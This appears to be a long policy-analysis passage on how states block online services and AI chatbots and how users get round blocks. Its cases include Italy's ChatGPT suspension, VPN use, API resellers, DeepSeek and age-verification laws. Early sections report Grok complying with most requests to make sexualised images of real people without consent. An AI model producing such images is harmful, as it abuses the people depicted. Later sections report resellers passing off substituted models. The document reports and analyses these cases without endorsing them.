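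The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters tested the chatbot after the announcement. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) at the end of the month, a fall that could easily be due to chance with so few prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

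The problem also continued in public after Indonesia and Malaysia had both lifted their blocks. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them, and about 3 percent of those conversations produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. The abuse persisted throughout the period. Users often asked for small edits, such as a more revealing outfit or a different pose, and nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

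That 3 percent is not directly comparable with AI Forensics' figures, which counted everyone in minimal clothing, including people who were not real or had agreed. Neither Fontana and colleagues nor Reuters tested Grok from inside Indonesia or Malaysia, where the country-specific limits may have been stricter. The evidence suggests that the number of public images fell sharply but not to zero.

In June WIRED still found new sexualised deepfakes of famous women, which users had made with Grok by describing scenes indirectly, and Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence yet that the new limits worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). By September X had restricted Grok more tightly but was still failing to remove abuse material that users posted, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*.

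### Whether the blocks caused it

The blocks came three or four days before the broader limits, so they could have helped to cause them. But several other governments were also pressing X at the time. Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted the company on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, the day X announced the broader limits.

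X introduced its first limit before any block existed, so it was not responding to one, though it may have been trying to avoid one. The main restriction on editing photographs came next and applied to all users, including those in countries that had blocked nothing. When Grok began refusing such requests, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) wrote in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* that the change was understood to affect users in the EU and Britain.

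Those places could also threaten X with more than a block. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whereas a block can cost it only what it earns in the country. If a country provides 2 percent of a company's revenue, the maximum fine equals five years of sales there. Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service, but it said in January that it would first have to clear a high bar, according to *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'* (Figueiredo, 2026). Lawsuits added to the pressure over the following months. InternetUA reports that in May SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, told prospective investors it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok.

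The pressure as a whole therefore meets the test for safety leverage. X took measures that reduced harm, and I doubt it would have taken them that week if nobody had objected. Indonesia and Malaysia's contribution is unknown, but I guess it was small. Their clearest achievement was getting X to a meeting and obtaining a letter.

### What blocking has won

Blocks and threats of blocks have led Steam and Wikimedia to register in Indonesia, and X to appoint a legal representative, pay fines and suspend accounts in Brazil. Nigeria obtained promises about an office and taxes. A company can do all of this without changing its product, yet Nepal still failed to get most platforms to register.

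Threats have occasionally changed how a system works. In 2010 India threatened to shut down BlackBerry's encrypted services because Indian security agencies could not read the messages. By the end of 2011 the manufacturer, Research In Motion, had set up a facility in Mumbai that helped the authorities intercept messenger traffic, though it maintained that it could not unlock corporate email. This was a substantial engineering concession, but its purpose was surveillance. Italy's data-protection authority won a more modest concession in April 2023, when OpenAI added an age check and a way to opt out of training before restoring ChatGPT in the country.

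None of these cases shows that a block made a provider adopt a difficult or expensive safety change in how it builds its system. The limits on Grok come closest, but they were fairly easy to adopt. Rival chatbots already refused such requests, so xAI did not have to invent anything, although it may have lost some of the traffic that the images had attracted. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points to deeper faults, including a safety team that reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia is known to have made a larger team or a retrained model a condition of restoring access.

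A regulator may have more success getting small defects fixed if it finds them itself. Ofcom used its formal powers to get information from X and found that some pornography behind age gates was still visible to accounts that had not proved their age. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not blocked anything. Malaysia's minister, by comparison, told parliament that the regulator had received 17 complaints about Grok and that X had promised nobody could misuse it to make sexual content.

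## How users get round a block

How much people keep using a service after a block (e in the bargaining model) depends on how the state blocks it and how much effort they will make to reach it.

### How a state blocks a service

To open a website, a device looks up the site's name in a directory, gets a numerical address, and sends traffic there through a network operator. A state can interfere at each step.

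Blocking a site's domain name is the cheapest method. The state orders operators to remove the name from their directories or to return a false address. This can be fairly precise. Indonesia's partial block of Wikimedia covered only the domain name used for logging in. But this method cannot block one page without blocking the rest of the site, and it has no effect on devices that use a directory run by someone else.

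Blocking a site's IP address is harder to avoid but does more damage, because thousands of unrelated sites may share an address. In April 2018 the Russian regulator blocked more than 15 million Amazon and Google addresses to stop the messaging service Telegram from moving between them. This disrupted shops, games and other services, while Telegram mostly kept working. Russia lifted the ban two years later.

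Operators can also install equipment that examines traffic and cuts connections to a banned service. Encryption hides what a user reads or writes, but the start of a connection usually reveals the site's name. The equipment is expensive, and when it misidentifies traffic, it cuts connections to services that aren't banned. Once it is in place, the state can also use it for surveillance.

The same equipment can throttle a service, slowing it down instead of cutting it off. Throttling is easier to deny, since users may blame their own connection. It can also slow unrelated sites by mistake. When Russia throttled Twitter in March 2021, its filter matched any domain containing "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com.

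Finally, a government can ask Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores in the country. This does not affect other internet traffic, but people who already have the app can usually keep using it, though without security updates, and the website still works.

A virtual private network (VPN) weakens all the network methods. It sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer elsewhere, which then contacts the service. The local operator sees only the connection to that computer. The VPN can also mask the user's location from the service, as The Economist's *Covid-19 inspired people to circumvent censorship in China* explains. A state can block VPNs too, but businesses use them to protect staff who work remotely, so a complete ban would hurt the economy. China blocks most VPN apps, but researchers found one in Apple's Chinese App Store, and downloads jumped when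 Wuhan locked down in January 2020.

A state can avoid this engineering by getting the provider to do the blocking. The provider can refuse connections from the country's IP addresses. It can also require a foreign phone number or payment card, which a network operator cannot do.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily forbade OpenAI to process the personal data of people in Italy. The order followed press reports of a data breach ten days earlier, according to a judgment by Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, gave users too little information, and did not keep out children under 13. Altman replied that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according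 to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI itself then took ChatGPT offline in Italy, as Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported.

The regulator set out its terms on 12 April in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to:

- explain how it processed data, in a notice that people in Italy would see before they registered
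- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
- let people object to the use of their data, and have false statements about them corrected or deleted, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- ask users their age at once, and introduce a proper age-verification system by 30 September
- run an information campaign on radio, television, the web and in newspapers

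ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, shown it on the sign-up page and added an online opt-out form, and it applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The age check applied only in Italy, ThePrint reported. The Garante initially demanded an age gate that relied on the age users typed in, so a child could get past it by entering a false one.

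In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that it had no system for checking ages and had not run the information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine in March 2026. By the time of the decision OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, so under EU rules the case belonged to the Irish regulator. Italy had been able to act alone in 2023 partly because OpenAI did not yet have a recognised European base.

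The ban was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could compare programmers there with those in other countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance that a programmer in Italy would publish a finished version of software on a given day fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. But such releases were already rare, at about 2.4 percent of user-days, and the programmers' total activity did not fall.

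*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces the first paper, reports a different result from a sample of more than 36,000 users that includes Spain. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, possibly because they no longer had to find and fix ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. The three results are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to be careful with claims that blocking a chatbot does great economic harm.

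The evidence on evasion is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. On a relative index from 0 to 100, Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than expected on the first working day of the ban and averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. The index doesn't measure how many people searched. Overall use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, hardly changed, but about 9 percent more people connected through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to detect. *Beyond Code* also finds that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to their old level afterwards.

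Nobody has measured how many Italians got round the ban, and some who searched for a VPN may not have reached ChatGPT. The missing figure also affects the productivity estimates. If 30 percent of the programmers evaded the ban and lost no productivity, an average fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of 8.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 12.4 percent, for the rest.

### Chinese scientists and ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Early users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country, and China had restrictions of its own. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these barriers kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

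Researchers asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve". They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted before journal publication. By August 2023, it flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. Baidu's Ernie Bot, ChatGPT's first major Chinese rival, opened to the general public only at the end of that month, so it can't explain the difference.

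On these figures, scientists did use ChatGPT more where it was prohibited, as the paper's title says, but this does not show that prohibition increased use. Chinese scientists often have to publish in English, so they have more to gain from a tool that improves it. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found use about two percentage points higher in the restricted ones. But more than 80 percent of the preprints from restricted countries were Chinese, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours. In the first two months after ChatGPT's release, there was no significant difference.

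The classifier also cannot measure how much anyone used ChatGPT. It counts a biologist who once paid someone with an account to polish an abstract the same as one who used ChatGPT all day. The restrictions could therefore have reduced use substantially without reducing the number of papers written with some help from ChatGPT. The study does show that a motivated professional could get access, and that a market in accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers quickly developed to provide it.

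### Instagram in China and VKontakte in Ukraine

Social network use is better recorded. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. About 53 percent of the activity therefore continued, even though users needed special software to get past the block. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China within a day.

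The people who kept using Instagram after the block had tended to receive more likes and comments, so they had more to lose. The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, points out that they could have installed a VPN earlier but did so only when they lost Instagram. With a VPN, they could also reach everything else that China blocked. New Twitter registrations from the mainland rose more than 600 percent on the day of the block. Most of the newcomers followed entertainers and athletes, but views of banned Wikipedia pages about Chinese politics also went up. The block had given many apolitical people a way to read about censored subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

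Older blocks were much more effective. Twitter had been blocked in mainland China since 2009, and before the Instagram block only about 0.026 percent of internet users there posted on it on a given day. In Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall, the figure was about 1.7 percent, some 65 times higher. These are rough estimates from tagged posts, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. People seldom bother to get round a block on a service they have never used when their friends use a domestic alternative.

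Ukraine's ban on VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, is the most informative case because so many people could evade it. The government ordered operators to block the site in May 2017, but using a VPN remained legal. Golovchenko's *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* compares users in Crimea, where the ban did not apply, with users just across the line in mainland Ukraine. In a summary for The Journal of Politics (2021), he reports that a month after the ban, at least 90 percent of users on the Ukrainian side were still logging in. Yet they posted far less than before, and the drop was as large among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones.

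So nearly everyone knew how to get in, but most of them, including people who presumably resented the ban, stopped doing it every day, even though the VPN added only a few seconds to the login. Golovchenko thinks a ban can work in this way if it slows people down, a similar service is still available, and the banned service is already well known. In the bargaining model, e therefore has to measure how much people use a service rather than how many people use it, because a provider funded by advertising earns very little from a customer who visits once a month.

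*The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles and found that VKontakte fell out of the country's ten most popular sites. Active users fell by about two-thirds, but those who remained were more closely connected to each other and more hostile to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019). Some of that change may be due to moderates leaving, which makes the average user more radical even if nobody changes their mind.

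A blocked chatbot might not lose as much use as VKontakte did. A social network gets worse for everyone as friends leave it, so a block that drives away half the users gives the other half a reason to leave. ChatGPT works just as well however many people in a country use it. But someone who wants a recipe or a cover letter would probably get it from a rival chatbot that is still available.

### Resold access, other apps and local models

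People can also reach an AI model through services that do not carry its name. Developers connect their software to a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone with an account could pass on requests from people who are not allowed to have one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) calls the services that sell such access "shadow APIs". OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict sales by region, and OpenAI warns that resellers may lose their accounts.

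Zhang and colleagues first examined the code behind papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one of these resellers. They then searched other public code for the same addresses and found 17 resellers used in 187 academic papers, mostly by authors in China and other places with restricted access. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

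They then tested three popular resellers to see whether customers got the model they had paid for. They sent each of 24 connections a set of questions whose answers help to identify a model. Eleven failed the test, and another three gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On one medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. The method gives probabilities rather than proof, and the other 14 resellers may be better or worse. A doctor who relied on one of these connections could not have known that something was wrong.

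On tests of harmful output, the resold models also scored differently from the official ones, sometimes lower and sometimes nearly twice as high. A block that sends people to resellers can therefore replace a model whose safeguards a regulator has examined with one that nobody has examined. The block also makes abuse harder to trace, because a reseller may send many customers' requests through a single account. If the provider closes that account, it cuts off harmless customers along with the dangerous one, who can switch to another reseller.

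The second route, which is often legal, is to use an app that a company abroad has built on the blocked model. The company sends requests to the model from its own servers, so a network operator inside the country sees only traffic to the app. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that during Italy's ban, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that relied on OpenAI's technology. This may not have mattered to the Garante, whose complaint was about ChatGPT's handling of personal data. But a regulator worried about what the model could do would have to find every app that used it, or get the provider to cut off those apps' customers in the country. The provider knows which companies buy access, but often doesn't know where their customers are.

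A user who downloads an open-weight model can then run it offline, so there may be no connection to block. A state can block the site that offers the download, but anyone who already has a copy can share it. Hardware is the main obstacle. A small model runs on a good laptop, while the largest need equipment that costs more than most individuals would pay. Someone who rents servers and offers a large model to the public is running an online service, which the state can try to block.

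### Which harms a block can reduce

The value of a block that some users can get round depends on whether harm comes from many casual users or a few determined ones. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and ten of them want its help with an attack. A block stops 90 percent of the ordinary users but only one of the ten. If each would-be attacker who gets the chatbot's help has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the block lowers the chance of at least one successful attack from about 40 percent to 37. Most ordinary users lose a useful tool, and the public gains almost no protection. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the people a state most wants to stop are also the most willing to work to get round the block.

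The same block would work much better against harms that grow with casual use. If children come across sexual material in proportion to how many of them use the chatbot, a block that stops 90 percent of them also prevents about 90 percent of the exposure. A block can do some good without stopping every teenager, but it would work less well on those who are looking for such material. Age-verification laws have already pushed some visitors towards sites that ignore the laws.

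Deliberate abuse can be casual too. The X users who had Grok undress people in photographs only had to reply to a post. Many would probably not have installed software to do it, so a small obstacle might have prevented much of that abuse, though not abuse by a stalker fixed on one victim. A national block protects victims only from people in the same country. While Indonesia was blocking Grok, someone in another country could still use it on a photograph of an Indonesian woman.

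VPNs also weaken safeguards that a provider applies only in certain countries. An Italian child who appeared to be in Switzerland would not have seen OpenAI's Italian age check, and X's promise to stop certain images where they are illegal depends on knowing where the user is. A regulator with some leverage gets more from a change to the model itself, because a refusal trained into the model works for users in every country. It also works for a reseller's customers, provided that the reseller is supplying the model it claims to sell.

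## When providers leave the market

A provider that does not want to meet a country's demands can withdraw. Pornhub, the largest pornography site, withdrew completely from most of the American states that told it to check visitors' ages. Other companies refuse to launch a product in a country, or launch it late. A provider may also stay but drop the feature that triggers the legal duty. According to Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the wiki host Miraheze turned off private communication between users in July 2025 because of Britain's Online Safety Act. Small services often refuse connections from a country's IP addresses, a method called geographic blocking, which a volunteer can set up in an afternoon.

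### Why exit ends the bargain

In the bargaining model, a provider loses about as much by leaving as it would from a lasting block, a loss of 70 in the earlier example of a market worth 100. If refusing a demand would certainly get it blocked, the provider will comply when that means losing 60 but leave when it means losing 80. A state that asks for 80 therefore gets nothing, although it could have had 60.

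The 30 percent of use that survived the block in that example continues, and the provider no longer has a reason to answer the state's letters or keep a representative there. The state can offer to let the provider back in, as Italy did with OpenAI, but a firm that left by choice has usually decided that the market is not worth meeting the state's conditions. The state can also fine the firm, but may have no way to collect.

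### DeepSeek in Italy

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, which had suspended ChatGPT two years earlier, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China, and what it used to train its models. The regulator gave the company 20 days to answer (Garante Privacy, 2025).

DeepSeek answered the next day, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). It said it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that EU data law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores. The Garante checked on 30 January and found the app gone but the website still working, with some limits on new accounts. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The breaches it found included having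 no representative in the EU and publishing the privacy policy only in English.

DeepSeek's website remained accessible from Italy, according to a December 2025 decision by Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025). On 10 December, more than ten months after the order, AGCM officials asked the chatbot a question in Italian and it answered. DeepSeek had lost little by leaving the app stores, since it offered the service free and did not advertise in Italy. It also had no offices outside China. Italians who missed the app could use ChatGPT, and because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, other companies could offer the same models from their own servers.

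The AGCM got more from DeepSeek than the Garante did. It opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek warned users about invented answers only with a vague line in English, "Generated by AI, for reference only". DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent Italian notice telling people to check every answer, to repeat a warning in replies on medical, legal and financial subjects, and to translate its terms of use. It also promised to make its models invent fewer answers. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that the Italian version would be the chatbot's first national version, and that DeepSeek faced a fine of up to €10 million if it broke its commitments. By early January the Italian site already had a longer warning than the English one.

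DeepSeek changed the warning only where a regulator had asked, which is good evidence of safety leverage, though over a very small measure. The promise about the models is weaker evidence, because every developer is trying to reduce invented answers, DeepSeek said it was already doing so, and the commitment set no target. The AGCM mainly demanded a few sentences and a translation, whereas the Garante had questioned the legal basis of the whole service, which would have been much more expensive to fix.

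### AI products withheld from the European Union

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's new software. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. It said that regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law would force it to open users' data to any assistant without essential protections, and that regulators had rejected its plan for a gradual roll-out over 18 months. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, replied that nothing in the act prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

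Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* promised the same assistant to EU users of its Mac computers and Vision headsets. The Digital Markets Act's access rules cover the iPhone and iPad systems but not those two, so the law probably does explain why Apple delayed the assistant on some devices and not others. It doesn't explain why Apple preferred to wait. The company may have been protecting users' data, its advantage over rival assistants, or both.

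Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thinks Apple is using the delay of Siri AI in Europe to put pressure on the European Commission, and that in October he expected the delay to last at least another five months. If he is right, Apple is reversing the usual threat by withholding a product to get a government to change its rules. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, notes that Apple had done this before. The earlier delay ended in spring 2025.

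In 2024, Meta said it would keep its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was "unpredictable". But it planned to release them in Britain, where data-protection law was nearly identical, so the wording of the law cannot have been the whole reason. Meta's licence withheld permission from people and companies in the EU, but because the models were open-weight, anyone who obtained a copy could still run it.

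In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data regulator said it had not received enough information. Bard launched there a month later, after Google agreed to give users clearer explanations and more controls.

These disputes concerned competition and personal data, so they do not show how a developer would respond if a foreign government demanded expensive work on a model's dangerous capabilities. They do show that large companies are willing to delay products for 450 million people.

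### Small forums and the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that host users' posts to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. When Ofcom began enforcing those duties in March 2025, dozens of small forums closed or blocked British users, according to *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws* (Attenborough, 2025). They included a forum for hamster owners and a site for residents of Charlbury, a small town in Oxfordshire. *Online Safety Act*, a campaigners' list of such closures, also includes a Wrexham football fansite dating from the 1990s and a forum for single fathers.

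LFGSS, a London cycling forum with about 50,000 monthly users, ran on donations of a few hundred pounds a month. Computing's *Online Safety Act's obligations spark concern among small site owners* reported that the forum's administrator expected compliance to cost tens of thousands of pounds, worried about personal liability and announced that it would close. The operator of another hobby site, quoted by Willison (2025), counted 250 pages of law and more than 3,000 of guidance.

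Some of these operators probably overestimated the danger. The operator Willison quotes cancelled a planned block of British users and decided to impose it only if Ofcom threatened the site directly. Archive Team found that the Hamster Forum came back after two months, apparently with its old posts intact. But frightening harmless sites into closing, even briefly, makes nobody safer. The forum's users presumably moved to Facebook or Reddit, which can afford lawyers.

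### Adult sites in the United States

Louisiana was the first U.S. state to require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Since January 2023, any site where more than a third of the material is pornographic has had to check a government ID or use a commercial age-checking service. Sites that don't comply face fines of up to $5,000 a day. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws, and the Supreme Court had upheld the one in Texas, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

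In response to state age-verification laws, Pornhub introduced age checks in Louisiana but blocked users in nearly all the other states that had them. Its Czech rival XVideos ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used this contrast to study where people went.

The researchers examined weekly Google searches in each state for "pornhub", "xvideos", "vpn" and "porn" from January 2022 to October 2024. To separate the laws' effects from national trends, they used synthetic control, which combines data from states without such a law to predict what searches in a state with one would have been had the law not existed. The estimated effect is the gap between the predicted and actual searches. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but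 they later shortened their list of search terms and dropped a planned placebo test.

Over the three months after an age-verification law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than predicted. Searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher, searches for VPNs 23.6 percent higher, and searches for "porn" 4.3 percent higher. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same figures for the two sites and for VPNs.

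Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the first two percentages don't cancel out, though they are nearly equal in size. If there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before a law, there would be 147 and 148 afterwards. The total would fall from 400 to 295, or by about 26 percent, and XVideos would gain roughly a third of what Pornhub lost.

Lang and colleagues also reran the analysis with different dates, methods and groups of states, producing 800 estimates for each term. The effect had the same direction in at least 98 percent of the estimates for the two sites and in 81 percent for VPNs. All the exceptions came from runs that counted from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect.

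Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, however. Worldwide, searches for the two sites correlate closely with their traffic (0.81 and 0.84), but regular visitors may type the address or use a bookmark. The two sites also have only about 40 percent of the market. Most importantly, the laws were meant to reduce the number of children who see pornography, and the data do not include anyone's age, so it is unclear from them whether that number fell.

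Pornhub's exit may not explain the shift. The site stayed in Louisiana, yet searches for it there fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with an average of 34 for all the states. The age check alone seems to have driven away as many people as a complete block did elsewhere, even though the state's system disclosed to the site only that a visitor was over 18.

A newer study measures the amounts better. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of about 550,000 Americans who had installed tracking software. Google places a VPN user wherever the VPN's server is, so somebody in Texas may disappear from the Texas figures. The tracking software records the visit either way. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions:

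- about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws
- 10 stopped

The panel included only adults, most of them on desktop computers, and the software could not track private browsing. The evidence on teenagers is indirect and contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, but use fell more on computers in homes with children than on those in homes without.

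Both studies find that people moved to sites that did not check ages, but neither measured whether those sites were less careful in other ways. Brown and colleagues did not find a shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and its sister site XNXX, which were already among the largest. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, points out that some free VPNs put users' privacy and security at risk.

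### When exit is the aim

Regulators sometimes want a provider to leave. Ofcom investigated the file-sharing services Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace over child sexual abuse material. All four blocked British users, and Ofcom closed the cases because people in Britain were now much less likely to encounter illegal material there. A suicide forum, the subject of Ofcom's first investigation under the act, also blocked British IP addresses. Few people would call these failures of regulation. The material is still available in other countries, but a desperate person in Britain is less likely to come across the forum.

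Letting firms leave may also improve the ones that stay. If a government gives way whenever a company threatens to leave, others will make the same threat. Regnier compared exempting Apple to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit, and other large platforms would have noticed such an exemption. The argument is reasonable, but none of these cases includes a measurement of whether the remaining providers raised their standards after another left.

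Whether an exit reduces harm depends on where the users go. Suppose a share e of the departing service's use continues through VPNs and a share m moves to a substitute. If the substitute causes k times as much harm per hour, total harm falls only when e + mk is less than 1. In the American study, about 60 percent of the time on restricted sites continued and 20 percent moved, so harm would fall as long as the substitutes were less than twice as harmful. XVideos is probably below that threshold. An AI model without safeguards might not be, if people turned to it for help with something dangerous after a chatbot with safeguards had left.

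Which providers leave also matters. A standard that drives out file-sharing sites with a record of abuse material, while ordinary ones stay, is probably working. If hobby forums close and the worst sites ignore the law, the standard is selecting for services that have large legal budgets or are willing to risk penalties. Better evidence would come from measuring harm before and after an exit, across all the services people use, and from checking whether the remaining providers adopted safeguards they did not adopt in countries without the rule.

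### Who can leave

The British forums also show that a provider's options depend on where it and its users are. Lemmy.zip, on a server in Finland, could escape the Online Safety Act by blocking British users. A Londoner running a forum for London cyclists had to comply, close or risk enforcement.

Frontier developers are in a similar position. DeepSeek could abandon Italy's app stores in a day, but leaving China would be harder because its staff and offices are there. OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT from a small country by changing a few settings. To escape American law, it would have to move thousands of employees and find another country with enough computers and electricity, and the American government could probably stop it from taking its most valuable technology abroad. It could more easily build its next data centre abroad, so even a home state's leverage may weaken over several years.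 But a company that objects to a rule in its home state usually has to obey it, fight it in court or lobby to change it.

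## How registration turns into control of content

Officials may want more than safety from a provider that registers and stays, and they can use the register for political control in three ways. They can require the provider to remove content and use that requirement against their critics, make it keep local staff whom they can fine or arrest, or refuse, delay or revoke its registration.

In the bargaining model, removals are among the easiest state demands for a platform to meet. Hiding one post from users in one country takes very little work, so c is close to zero, and a fairly weak threat may be enough to make the platform comply. The main drawback for the platform is the precedent it sets.

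### Removals in Indonesia

Indonesia's registration regulation also requires operators to remove prohibited content, including anything that causes public unrest. Two Indonesian groups, the digital-rights organisation SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi, have been tracking what happens to political posts. By 8 November 2026 they had counted 127 items that platforms had removed or restricted, and they attributed 94 of these to requests from Komdigi, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). Two months earlier they had counted 73 and attributed 66 to Komdigi.

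Alfianto (2026) reported in *127 Konten Kritis Dibatasi di Medsos, 74 % Dikaitkan dengan Permintaan Komdigi* that the most common subjects were criticism of President Prabowo Subianto and criticism of officials and the government, with 32 items each. Those figures include posts that platforms restricted under their own rules, 33 in all. Even if all 33 criticised the president, officials or the government, the groups would still attribute the restriction of the other 31 to the ministry.

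Thirteen items concerned forest and land fires. Two people who wrote on X that the president was slow to put out the fires received notices citing a ministry request over allegedly unlawful content. So did someone who mourned the animals caught in a fire at Way Kambas, a national park in Sumatra. Meta's Threads mostly used geolocking, which hides a post from Indonesian IP addresses but leaves it visible abroad.

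The government had already denied restricting such posts. Prayoga's *Meta AI Sebut Komdigi Minta Blokir Konten Demo, Pemerintah Membantah* (2026) reported that a deputy minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, said in October that there was no restriction on any content. CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bantah Pemerintah Minta Platform Hapus Konten Karhutla* (2026) reported that the minister, Meutya Hafid, denied asking platforms to delete criticism about the fires. The notices on X are hard to reconcile with either statement.

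After the November figures came out, the ministry was more conciliatory. Mediodecci Lustarini, a senior official, welcomed the monitoring and offered to compare the ministry's records with the groups' data (Alfianto, 2026, *Ramai Pembatasan Konten Kritik, Komdigi Ajak SAFEnet dan Remotivi Cocokkan Data*). Lustarini could not yet confirm which posts made up the 94, said the true number might be higher or lower, and accepted that some removals might have been mistakes. Four days later, civil-society groups held a public debate on the removals, but the minister did not attend (Prayoga, 2026, *94 Konten Kritis Dihapus atas Permintaan Komdigi, Ini Temuan Remotivi dan SAFEnet*).

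### What 127 reports can show

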